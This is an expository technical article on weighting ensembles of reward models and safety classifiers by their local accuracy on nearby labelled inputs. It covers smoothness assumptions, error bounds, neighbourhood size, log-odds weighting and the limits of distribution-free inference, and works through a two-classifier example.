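# Smoothness assumptions behind applying local competence weights to unchecked inputs

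## Weighting models by their record on similar inputs

Local competence weighting combines the outputs of an ensemble, or group of models, by giving the most weight on each input to the models with the best record on similar inputs. In work on large language models, the ensemble can consist of reward models or safety classifiers, which score or screen text in place of human judges. Both kinds of model are accurate on some subjects and poor on others, so using the same weights for every input leaves some of their skill unused. But accuracy can be measured only on inputs with a trusted label, and most inputs that a deployed system receives have none. Local weighting therefore applies accuracy measured on checked inputs to inputs that nobody has checked.

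### Reward models and safety classifiers

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number for the quality of the response. Its training data are comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or an automated check ranked higher. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula that links the scores r to the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x:

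P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer odds of about 7 to 1. Developers use the scores to guide a language model's training, filter data, or pick the best of several candidate answers.

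A safety classifier, or guardrail, checks what a user sends to a language model or what the model sends back and labels it safe or unsafe, often with a probability of harm. It is separate from the language model, so when a policy changes, developers can retrain the classifier without changing the larger model.

The members of an ensemble of reward models or safety classifiers differ in where they are accurate. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, tested 19 guardrails on material from eight domains. They scored each by F1, a figure out of 100 that is high only if the guardrail catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms. LLM Guard, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 79.2 on material from streaming services and 49.0 on code generation. IBM's Granite Guardian 5B scored 67.4 and 64.0, so which of the two is better depends on the material. Kang and colleagues suspect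 that these differences come from the style of text each developer trained on, though they did not test this.

Definitions of harm also differ. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks agent safety rules, but the act may fall outside the usual definitions of harmful content, as Mo, Wen and colleagues point out in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). A classifier built around one set of rules will be weak on cases that only the other covers.

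Reward models also change rank from one type of question to another. Malik and colleagues asked each model to find the one correct response among four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average, was right on 84.6% of the factuality items and 77.6% of the mathematics items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, was right on 75.5% and 89.8%. *BaseReward* (2025) attributes such differences to the training data and the base model.

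*SafeRoute* (2025) compares two safety classifiers of different sizes, Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothetical selector that uses the larger classifier only where it is right and the smaller one is wrong scores clearly higher than either. Making that choice requires the true label, so the selector's score is an upper limit on what choosing between the two classifiers could achieve.

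### Competence as a function of the input

Competence is the probability that a member's verdict on a given input agrees with a careful human label. For a safety classifier the verdict is safe or unsafe; for a reward model it is which of two responses is better. In symbols, the competence of member m on input x is

c_m(x) = P(the verdict of m agrees with the label | x)

A model's competence, c_m(x), depends on the input x, as it does in the literature on choosing classifiers case by case. *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (2026), for example, defines competence as how likely each classifier is to be right on the current input. An overall accuracy such as 90% is the average of c_m(x) over whichever inputs were in the test.

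Competence at a single input x can be a probability even if the classifier always returns the same verdict on the same text, for two reasons. Careful labellers sometimes disagree about the right verdict, and in practice x stands for a summary of the input that many slightly different texts share or nearly share, so competence at x is the member's success rate over all of them. Some ensembles instead weight members by their self-reported confidence, but a classifier can report a 99% probability of harm for a harmless prompt, and only a comparison with labels can show how often it is right.

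An input's representation, or embedding, is a vector that summarises the input. A language model or a simpler program computes it from the text, and it often has several hundred or several thousand numbers. The distance between two vectors is used to measure how alike their inputs are. The labelled inputs that count as similar to a given input form its neighbourhood.

An unchecked input has no trusted label to compare the members' verdicts with, so the weights applied to it come from the members' records on labelled inputs. Pooled weights use each member's record on the whole labelled set and are the same for every input. Local weights use each member's record on labelled inputs in the neighbourhood of the input being judged.

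### From local accuracy to dynamic ensemble selection

The idea came from medical imaging. In *Computer-aided Diagnosis and Automated Screening of Digital Mammograms*, Woods (1995) wanted to combine six classifiers that labelled single pixels of breast X-rays as normal or abnormal. Most methods at the time measured a classifier's accuracy over all the training data. Woods thought it reasonable to assume that a classifier would perform similarly on nearby samples, and based a procedure on that assumption.

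All six classifiers label the new pixel. If they agree, the program uses that label. If they disagree, it finds the K labelled pixels nearest to the new one, measures how accurate each classifier was on them, and uses the label from the most accurate classifier. Woods tried two measures of accuracy. "Overall local accuracy" is the share of neighbours that the classifier labelled correctly. "Local class accuracy" is the share it labelled correctly among only those neighbours to which it gave the same label as it now gives the new pixel. Local class accuracy did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

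The data came from 40 mammograms, split so that no image was used for both training and testing. At settings that detected more than 80% of abnormal pixels, the method's false positive rate was 0.5 to 2 percentage points lower than that of the best single classifier. On an image of two or three million pixels, that means 10,000 to 60,000 fewer false positives. The results somewhat overstate the method's performance because Woods chose the best neighbourhood size, K = 10, after seeing the test scores, and because the neighbours came from the classifiers' training data, where the classifiers are likely to look more accurate than they are. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, then tested the approach on five real data sets and found that it compared well with other ways of combining classifiers. Later authors usually trace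 the method to this paper.

A family of methods called dynamic ensemble selection followed. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018) divide the process into three steps in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*.

The first step is to define the neighbourhood, which this literature calls the region of competence. Most methods use the K nearest labelled inputs. The *DES-KNN* method in the software library DESlib uses seven by default and offers three distance measures.

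The next step is to estimate each member's competence, most simply as the share of neighbours on which it was right. One alternative, META-DES, trains another model to predict from local accuracy, confidence and other signs whether to count a member's vote.

The last step uses the estimates to choose or weight the classifiers. Woods kept a single classifier. Other methods keep every member that meets some threshold, such as doing better than chance among the neighbours. Still others keep all members and weight each by its estimate, which *FedDES* (2026) calls dynamic weighting. Georgiou and Mavroforakis (2013) had already used local accuracy this way in *A game-theoretic framework for classifier ensembles using weighted majority voting*. Current systems that route each comparison to one reward model, or each question to one language model, resemble the single-classifier version.

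Labelled neighbours are more useful for judging the members than for predicting a new input's class directly. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues compared the two uses on 30 data sets, with 18 selection methods and seven neighbours throughout. A majority vote of the neighbours' labels was right 77.4% of the time on average, and the best selection method 83.9%. The advantage came from hard inputs, where most neighbours belonged to a different class from the new input. The neighbours' vote was nearly always wrong there, but a member with its decision boundary in the right place could still be right on both sides of it. On easy inputs, the majority vote did better.

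Choosing models by their local record is still risky as a default. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) reports that selection methods struggled to pick a competent classifier even when the pool was certain to contain one. In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) compared a single fixed blend of regression models with separate weights for each region of the input space. Regional weights helped on gas-turbine emissions data but hurt on flight-delay data. In a further test, one input-dependent combination would have had over 30 times the error of the fixed blend if it had been used without first being checked on labelled data.

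### What a local weight assumes

The field's key assumption, which Farhangian, Ensina and colleagues (2025) state in *DRES*, is that a classifier with a good record on inputs resembling a new one will also get the new one right. This combines three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

- **Smooth competence:** a member's competence changes only slowly from one input to a similar one, so its record on the neighbours is close to its competence on the unchecked input.
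- **A suitable similarity measure:** inputs that lie close together in the chosen representation are alike in the respects that make members right or wrong.
- **Covariate shift with overlap:** the mix of inputs may differ between the labelled set and actual use, but each member's chance of being right on any given input stays the same, and every kind of input met in use also occurs in the labelled set.

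The second assumption is easy to overlook because every representation gives an input some nearest neighbours, relevant or not. In their work on fake news detection, Farhangian and colleagues found that the same article could have easy cases as neighbours in one representation and hard cases in another. Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018) argue in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter* that most dynamic selection systems did no better than fixed ones because of poor neighbourhoods.

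Mo and colleagues' results are a warning about the third. They compared two ways of routing prompts to a set of specialist guardrails, a nearest-neighbour rule and a language model trained for the task. On prompts from two sources that neither router had seen, F1 on unsafe prompts fell from 71 to 29 with the nearest-neighbour rule and from 91 to 66 with the largest trained router. Both systems used the same specialists, so much of the difference between them must come from the routing. The drops could also have other causes, because the prompts were unfamiliar to the specialists too.

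More labels of the same kind do not remove the need for these assumptions. Even if the models' accuracies on the labelled inputs are known exactly, the weights can be wrong for an unchecked input, because the models' accuracies may be different around that input.

### A running example

Suppose an ensemble has two safety classifiers, A and B, and its operators have tested both on 2,000 labelled prompts. Of these, 1,600 are ordinary requests and 400 are about coding.

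| Labelled prompts | Number | A is right on | B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,600 | 1,520 (95%) | 1,340 (83.75%) |
| Coding | 400 | 280 (70%) | 360 (90%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,700 (85%) |

A is better overall by five points, but B would have come out ahead if more than 36% of the prompts had been about coding, even if each classifier's performance on each group stayed the same. In the representation the operators use, ordinary and coding prompts are on average 0.3 apart.

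For an unchecked prompt about coding, the 50 nearest labelled prompts lie at a mean distance of 0.06. Both members are right on 33 of them, only B on 12, only A on 2, and neither on 3, so A is right on 35 (70%) and B on 45 (90%). The estimated competence gap, the difference between two members' competence on the same input, is 20 points in B's favour.

The members disagree about the new prompt. A gives it a 0.20 probability of harm and B gives it 0.70, and the system blocks anything above 0.50. If the weights add up to one and B's weight is w, the combined probability is

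0.20 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w = 0.20 + 0.50w

so the system blocks the prompt only if w is greater than 0.60. An operator who relies on the member with the better record overall takes A's verdict and lets the prompt through. One who goes by the neighbourhood, as Woods did, takes B's and blocks it.

When the models are blended, the result depends on how the weights are set. Setting weights in proportion to local accuracy gives B 0.56 and a combined probability of 0.48, so the prompt still passes. A classic rule for voters with independent errors makes each weight proportional to log(c / (1 − c)), where c is the member's competence. Under this rule, differences between highly competent members affect the weights much more. With local accuracies, B's weight is 0.72 and the combined probability is 0.56, which is high enough to block the prompt. With pooled accuracies, B's weight is 0.44 and the combined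 probability is 0.42, so the prompt passes.

Suppose the operators use the sharper rule and block the prompt. Even if every label behind that decision is correct and B really is right on 90% of the neighbourhood, B was still wrong on five neighbours. Perhaps those were harmless requests for help with security testing, which B flagged because they contained the word "exploit". If the new prompt is another such request, B's competence on it is far below 90%, and the local weights gave the wrong member the deciding weight.

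## Estimating competence from nearby labels and bounding the error

In the running example, B's local record of 90% comes from 50 labels, none of them for the new prompt. An operator can calculate the sampling error from having so few labels and, given an assumption about smoothness, bound the error from using neighbours. These two errors together show whether the labels support ranking B above A.

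### Three ways to average nearby results

The common estimators all average a member's results over labelled inputs. They differ in which inputs they count, and how heavily. Let a_m,i be 1 if member m agreed with the label on input i and 0 if it did not. In symbols, the k-nearest-neighbour estimate is

ĉ_m(x) = (1/k) × Σ a_m,i, summing over the k labelled inputs nearest to x

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula with errors in place of successes. Routing prompts to language models poses almost the same estimation problem as weighting reward models or classifiers, and much of the recent evidence comes from work on routing.

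Evidence from LLM routing favours larger neighbourhoods than the seven inputs DESlib uses by default. *RouterBench* (2024) tried 5, 10 and 40 neighbours and got its best results with 40. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) scored routers from 0 to 100 on the quality they achieved across a range of budgets. Increasing the number of neighbours from 10 to 100 raised the average score from 49.2 to 52.7.

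A kernel estimate uses every labelled input but gives the near ones more weight. The standard form, named after Nadaraya and Watson, is

ĉ_m(x) = Σ K(dᵢ/h) a_m,i / Σ K(dᵢ/h)

where dᵢ is the distance from x to labelled input i, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A common choice of K is the Gaussian, K(u) = exp(−u²/2). With h = 0.05, a label at distance 0.02 has weight 0.92, one at 0.10 has weight 0.14, and one at 0.30 has practically none. *META-DES* (2018) lists several older selection methods that weight neighbours by distance in a similar spirit. Because a Gaussian never quite reaches zero, the formula returns a number even for an input far from every label, where the number means little.

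Adding labels does not remove all of a kernel estimate's error. *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression* (2020) bounds the bias that remains at a fixed bandwidth as the number of observations goes to infinity. The bound depends on how fast the function being estimated and the density of inputs can change. Density matters because if there are more labels on one side of a point, that side has more influence on the average.

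Per-cluster averages use fixed groups instead of a neighbourhood that moves with each input. Jitkrittum and colleagues first cluster a large set of unlabelled prompts by their embeddings. They then assign a smaller labelled set to those clusters and record each model's error rate in each one. For a new prompt, they use the error rates from the cluster whose centre is nearest. A single cluster gives pooled weights, and adding clusters makes the weights more local.

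Clusters gave a better trade-off between cost and quality than nearest neighbours on the four benchmarks that Jitkrittum and colleagues used. Each new model had only a small labelled set, which may have favoured clusters because they average over more labels. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 21 routing methods, found the two nearly equal, at 76.8% and 77.0% average accuracy.

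### The Lipschitz and Hölder conditions

The usual way to make the assumption of smooth competence exact is the Lipschitz condition:

|c_m(x) − c_m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′

L is the smoothness bound, the most that competence can change per unit of distance. With L = 1, two inputs 0.06 apart can differ in competence by at most 6 percentage points. L depends on the distance measure, so if a different representation doubles every distance, L halves.

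The same condition can apply to the competence gap, g(x) = c_B(x) − c_A(x), with its own L. The bound on this gap is the relevant one for ranking two members.

The Hölder condition is more general. It replaces the distance with a power of it:

|c_m(x) − c_m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)^α, with α between 0 and 1

Setting α = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. A smaller α allows sharper changes over short distances. With L = 1 and α = 0.5, competence can differ by up to 0.24 between inputs 0.06 apart, compared with 0.06 when α = 1. Halving the distance reduces the 0.24 limit by only 29%.

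Tekin, Yoon and van der Schaar (2015), in *Adaptive Ensemble Learning with Confidence Bounds*, assume that the accuracy of every prediction rule in their system obeys a Hölder condition with a known α. They argue that patients with similar lab tests, symptoms and demographics probably have the same illness. This argument is about labels more than accuracy, because even if two similar patients have the same illness, a rule can give them different predictions and be right about only one.

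### Deriving the error bound

For each neighbour i, let Dᵢ be +1 if only B was right, −1 if only A was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The estimated gap is the average:

ĝ(x) = (1/k) × Σ Dᵢ

The target is g(x), the true gap at the new input. It helps to introduce a quantity that nobody observes: ḡ, the average of the true gaps at the neighbours' own positions. The error then splits in two:

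ĝ(x) − g(x) = [ĝ(x) − ḡ] + [ḡ − g(x)]

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) uses a split of this kind in its proof for nearest-neighbour estimates. The first bracketed term is noise from having only k labels, and the second is bias from averaging over inputs other than x.

The Lipschitz condition limits the bias. The gap at neighbour i differs from the gap at x by at most L × dᵢ, so the average gap over the neighbours differs from g(x) by at most L times their mean distance d̄:

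|ḡ − g(x)| ≤ L × d̄

Ordinary sampling theory handles the noise. If the neighbours' results are independent and Dᵢ has standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is s/√k, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Adding the two parts gives

|ĝ(x) − g(x)| ≤ L × d̄ + 1.96 × s/√k

with about 95% confidence, provided L is large enough. More labels at the same distances shrink only the second term.

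The same argument applies to the other estimators, with d̄ as the weighted mean distance for a kernel estimate or the mean distance from x to the cluster's labelled inputs for a cluster estimate. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound for clusters without assuming smoothness. The ideal version of their router, which uses every cluster's true error rates, does worse than the best possible router by at most a certain discrepancy. This discrepancy is the average over inputs of the largest difference, across models and clusters, between a model's error rate in the cluster and its error rate on the input itself. A Lipschitz condition is one way to limit it.

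The sampling term is valid only if the members did not train on the labelled inputs and the results are independent. Members that trained on those inputs will look better than they are, as Woods's classifiers probably did. If the 50 neighbours are rewordings of ten original prompts, they contain less information than 50 unrelated prompts would. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, accounts for this by modelling groups of related questions as a separate source of variation.

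### The example with numbers

B alone was right on 12 of the 50 neighbours, and A alone was right on 2. The estimated gap is therefore (12 − 2)/50 = 0.20. The average of Dᵢ² is 14/50 = 0.28, so the variance is 0.28 − 0.20² = 0.24. The standard error is √(0.24/50) = 0.069, and the 95% half-width is 0.136.

The mean distance to the neighbours is 0.06. If L = 1 for the gap, the bias allowance is 0.06 and the total allowance is 0.196. B's lead could then be anywhere between 0.004 and 0.396, so B is ahead, though possibly by very little. If L = 2, the total is 0.256 and the range is −0.056 to 0.456, so A could be the better member on this prompt and the labels do not support a ranking. The conclusion changes at about L = 1.07, so it depends on which value of L the operator can justify.

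With only 14 disagreements, the normal approximation behind the 1.96 is rough. An exact sign test gives a probability of 0.013 that 14 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. Like the interval, this indicates a real difference among the neighbours. Neither the test nor the interval before the bias allowance shows whether that difference extends to the new prompt.

### Comparing members on the same neighbours

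The paired calculation shows a clear difference between members A and B on these 50 labels, but checking whether their separate intervals overlap would not. A's interval would be 0.70 ± 0.127 and B's 0.90 ± 0.083, so they would overlap between 0.817 and 0.827 even before any allowance for distance.

Part of the reason is that checking for overlap adds the two half-widths together, 0.210 in this case. That is too strict even for independent samples, for which the correct half-width on the difference is 0.152. The rest of the improvement comes from inputs that are hard or easy for both members. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out, the variance of a difference is

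Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When two members tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls, from 0.30 to 0.24 in the example.

The benefit can be much larger. Wang considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance at the usual 5% level, and a paired one needs about 8. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing needs no further data, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it wherever practicable.

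Pairing can also reduce the allowance for distance. If each member's competence has a smoothness bound of 1, separate estimates need an allowance of 0.06 each, or 0.12 for the comparison. But competence often changes because inputs become harder for all members, and such changes partly cancel in the difference between two members' competence. That difference may therefore have a smaller smoothness bound than the sum of the two separate bounds.

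With more members, the operator makes more comparisons and is more likely to find a false lead. Five members form ten pairs. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, would increase the half-width from 0.136 to 0.194. Even with L = 1, the allowance would then be 0.254, and B's lead of 0.20 would no longer exceed it. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and likewise concluded that claims about rankings must account for pairing and the number of comparisons.

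### How large a neighbourhood to use

A larger neighbourhood has less sampling error but includes labels further from x. The table below shows this trade-off for the running example. It assumes that the labelled inputs are spread evenly over two dimensions, so their mean distance from x grows with the square root of k. It also assumes that the members' results keep the same proportions at every neighbourhood size.

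| Neighbours (k) | Mean distance | Sampling half-width | Total allowance, L = 1 | Total allowance, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.042 | 0.192 | 0.234 | 0.277 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.136 | 0.196 | 0.256 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.181 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.120 | 0.068 | 0.188 | 0.308 |
| 400 | 0.170 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.387 |

The best neighbourhood size is about 113 if L = 1 and about 57 if L = 2, since the neighbourhood should be smaller when competence varies more sharply. For L = 2, no size brings the allowance below the estimated gap of 0.20, so adjusting k cannot make the ranking reliable. DESlib's default of seven neighbours would have a sampling half-width of 0.36, which is too wide to rank members 20 points apart whatever L is.

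The general form of this trade-off is a standard result in statistics. With n labels in d dimensions, the distance to the k-th nearest label grows roughly as (k/n)^(1/d). *Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients* (2020) gives a bound for a Lipschitz function with the same two parts as above, one shrinking as 1/√k and the other growing as L × (k/n)^(1/d). Setting them equal and ignoring constants gives

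k ≈ n^(2/(d+2)), with an error of order n^(−1/(d+2))

This is the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster under the Lipschitz condition alone. *Nearest neighbor empirical processes* (2021) credits the result to Stone (1982). A faster rate therefore requires further assumptions about competence, for example that it depends on a few known features of the input.

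### The dimension problem

Because the exponent is −1/(d+2), the error shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. Halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many labels, or 16 times as many in 2 dimensions and 4,096 times as many in 10.

Covering a unit square with labels spaced 0.1 apart takes about 10 × 10 = 100 labels. At the same spacing, a unit cube in 10 dimensions takes about 10^10, or ten billion. With any realistic number of labels, most inputs in a high-dimensional space therefore have no labels nearby, and the nearest labels are hardly closer than the rest.

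In the formulas, d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which real inputs vary. It is usually far smaller than the several hundred numbers in an embedding. Li estimated it at between 2 and 28 for one set of routing data. The grid would need a manageable number of labels at the lower end, but 10^28 labels at 28 dimensions.

Results from routing are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found nearest neighbours at or near the top on all of them. Even so, the best routers were 11 to 29 points less accurate than an ideal router, which always picks a model with a correct answer if any has one. They also tested how well the estimates ranked models, using pairs in which one model was right on a query and the other wrong. Nearest neighbours gave the right model the higher estimate in 67% to 89% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, compared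 with 50% for guessing.

Much of that success came from identifying the models that are strong overall. The routers kept picking the models with the best general record, even on hard queries, where correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. Increasing the training queries from 23,000 to 302,000 and using a larger embedding model raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by only half a point. In 10 dimensions, 13 times as many labels would shrink the error bound by about a fifth, so the theory predicts slow progress. Lu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the text of a query does not indicate which model will fail on it. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that local estimates from ordinary embeddings will often add little to pooled ones.

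### An ensemble with a proven regret bound

Tekin and colleagues use the Hölder condition to derive a guarantee for a complete system. In it, each of several learners receives some of the measurements for a case, such as a patient, and chooses among its own prediction rules. An ensemble learner then combines their predictions.

Each learner divides its d-dimensional input space, scaled to a unit cube, into m^d small cubes and tracks every rule's accuracy in each cube. For a new case it uses the rule with the highest recorded accuracy in that cube, plus a bonus for rules it has rarely tried there. Its regret is the number of correct predictions it loses over T cases, compared with always using the best rule for each case. The bound on regret has two main terms:

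- **Smoothness:** 2L × d^(α/2) × m^(−α) × T, because accuracy can vary within a cube.
- **Sampling:** a term that grows roughly as √(m^d × T), because more cubes mean fewer labels in each.

The best balance is m ≈ T^(1/(2α+d)). Regret per case then shrinks roughly as T^(−α/(2α+d)), which for α = 1 has the same exponent as the minimax rate. With α = 1 and a million labelled cases, this factor is 0.03 in 2 dimensions and 0.32 in 10, and the constants that multiply it make the bound larger. If limited memory caps the number of cubes, the smoothness term per case stays the same however long the system runs.

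In a variant called Contextual Hedge, the ensemble learner also divides its inputs into cubes. It keeps separate weights for the members in each cube and lowers a member's weight exponentially with its mistakes there, which amounts to local competence weighting. For M members, its regret is at most 2√(T × m^d × ln M). This bound needs no smoothness condition because it compares the system with the best single member in each cube rather than the best member for each input.

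These guarantees require the true label after every prediction so that the system can correct bad weights. An operator who weights members on unchecked inputs doesn't have those labels and must rely on the error bound for a fixed set of labels.

### Turning competence into weights

The sharper rule in the running example weights each member by its log-odds of being right:

w_m = ln(c_m / (1 − c_m))

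Weighting each member's vote by log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the member's competence, minimises the chance of a wrong decision if the competences are known, the members' errors are independent, and both labels are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). A member's verdict of "unsafe" multiplies the odds that the input is unsafe by c/(1 − c), and a verdict of "safe" divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted sum of votes. If one label is more common than the other, the sum needs an extra term for the base rate.

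In the example, A's weight is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and B's is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, which gives B its 72% share. The system uses these shares to blend probabilities, although the proof of the weighting rule covers only votes.

If B's true competence on this prompt were 0.80, its weight would be 1.39 and its share 62%. The combined probability would be 0.51, barely enough to block the prompt. The prompt would pass if B's competence were below about 0.78. Given the labels, B's true competence could be as low as 0.76, because its sampling half-width is 0.083 and a smoothness bound of 1 on its competence adds 0.06.

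#### Errors near certainty

The same error in the competence c changes the weight much more when c is close to 1. The slope of the log-odds is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. Among 50 neighbours, one extra mistake, or one wrong label that makes a correct prediction count as a mistake, lowers the weight by 0.08 for a member that was right on 30, by 0.20 for one that was right on 45, and by 0.71 for one that was right on 49.

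A member that was right on all 50 nearby labeled inputs gets infinite weight and overrules every other member. A member with a true competence of 0.94, which should have a weight of only 2.75, would get all 50 right about one time in 20.

Estimating the weight of a highly competent member accurately takes many labels. Estimating it to within 0.5 with 95% confidence takes roughly 170 labels at a competence of 0.90 and 1,550 at 0.99. A formal guarantee by Berend and Kontorovich also requires a number of labels that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − c) as the competence c approaches 1.

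Berend and Kontorovich analyse two safer formulas. One adds imaginary results to the record. If a member was right on r of k neighbours, its weight is

w = ln((r + α) / (k − r + β))

where α and β are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures (this α is unrelated to the Hölder exponent). With one of each, a perfect record on 50 neighbours earns 3.93 instead of infinity, while B's share in the example hardly moves, from 72.2% to 71.5%. The other formula, meant for very small samples, is w = ĉ − 0.5. It gives B 67% and still blocks the prompt.

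In simulations of five members with random competences, the formula with imaginary results did best at every sample size. The plain log-odds rule needed about 60 labels per member to overtake ĉ − 0.5, more than the 50 in the example's neighbourhood. The simulations gave the formula with imaginary results an advantage, because the formula's settings matched the way the competences were drawn. Still, it takes almost no extra work to use and removes the infinite weights.

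#### Members that share errors

The log-odds rule treats each vote as separate evidence. Suppose the operators include a third classifier that is a near-copy of A and always gives the same score. It adds no new information, but it has A's weight of 0.85, so B's share of the total weight drops from 72% to 56%. The combined probability falls to 0.48, and the system lets the prompt through.

Language models that act as judges share many errors even when they are not copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

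effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39 on the main data set, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns were predicted to be right about 94% of the time.

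Weighting judges by accuracy, and a more elaborate method that estimates each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. The effective number of independent judges was also about two on a preference task from RewardBench, which is closer to the work of reward models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open-weight judges, equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

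With two members, an operator can avoid the independence assumption by counting which was right when they disagreed. In the example, B was right in 12 of 14 disagreements, or 86%, whereas the log-odds rule implies 79%. Counting becomes impractical with many more members, because ten members can be right or wrong in 1,024 combinations, which 50 neighbours cannot cover. Choosing the one member with the best local record, as Woods did, also avoids the assumption. It loses whatever the other members could add, which was very little in Kohli's tests.

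## Choosing and defending a smoothness bound

In the running example, whether the labels support ranking B above A depends on the smoothness bound L, so the operators need a reason for the value they choose. Any set of labels can establish only a lower limit on L, so the upper limit has to come from an argument about how the members behave.

### Why labels cannot set an upper limit

Even if the operators knew the exact competence gap at all 2,000 labelled prompts, more than one function could fit those values. One might change slowly everywhere. Another might match it except in a tiny region around the new prompt, where the gap drops to −0.50 and A is far better. The labels can't distinguish the two because no labelled prompt lies in that region. Extra labels leave less room for such a drop but can't rule it out.

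Real labels give even less information, because each one records only whether a member was right once. B was right on 45 of the 50 neighbours, as we would expect from a steady competence of 0.90. The same record would be just as likely if B were always right at 90% of the points in the area and always wrong at the other 10%, with the two kinds of point finely mixed. If no prompt is repeated, no amount of data can distinguish these cases.

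Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability, at a new input, of any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether B agrees with the label. A 95% interval is distribution-free if it contains that probability at least 95% of the time, averaged over new inputs, whatever the distribution of inputs and outcomes. Barber proved that such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. The interval therefore extends to 0 or 1 at least that often.

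A minimum length follows. Suppose B's competence has the same value c everywhere, and let t be the smaller of c and 1 − c. If the interval may miss with probability α, where α is below 0.5, its average length is at least

1 − α/(2t) if α < t, or t/(2α) if α ≥ t

The minimum width of a 95% interval is 0.92 at a competence of 0.70, 0.75 at 0.90 and 0.10 at 0.99. The formula does not include the number of labels, so these widths are the same for 50 labels and 50 million. Intervals that wide could hardly ever separate B from A.

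The theorem excludes inputs that recur with positive probability. If many users paste in the same jailbreak (a text written to get around a model's safety rules), the operators can label it and check whether each member is right about it.

Estimating averages over regions also requires no smoothness assumption. Barber constructs an interval close to the minimum length by dividing the inputs into regions and estimating the average probability in each. In the example, B leads by 0.20 on the 400 labelled coding prompts. If the members disagree on coding prompts in general as often as they do on the 50 neighbours, the 95% half-width is 0.048. B is therefore clearly better on coding prompts as a group, whatever L is. The operators need an assumption about L only when they apply that average to a single prompt.

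### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

An operator might want a guarantee that is stronger than an overall average but weaker than a guarantee for each input. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for one for intervals that predict a numerical outcome, which for a reward model could be the score a human would give a response. In their example, a doctor predicts each patient's change in blood pressure, and the intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under the age of 25.

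Earlier work had shown that 95% coverage at every input, with no assumptions about the distribution, requires intervals of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues therefore asked only for 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate from α to α × δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, everybody gets a 99.5% interval, and even if all the misses fall within a single group of 10%, the miss rate there is only 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every such group with much shorter intervals.

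The requirement is demanding because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of, such as the set of exactly those inputs where the method fails. The same paper gives a method that works for groups chosen beforehand. It calculates the margin of error needed in each group and, for each new input, uses the widest margin among the groups that contain it. An operator could make such a promise for coding prompts, prompts in Spanish and prompts longer than a page, for example.

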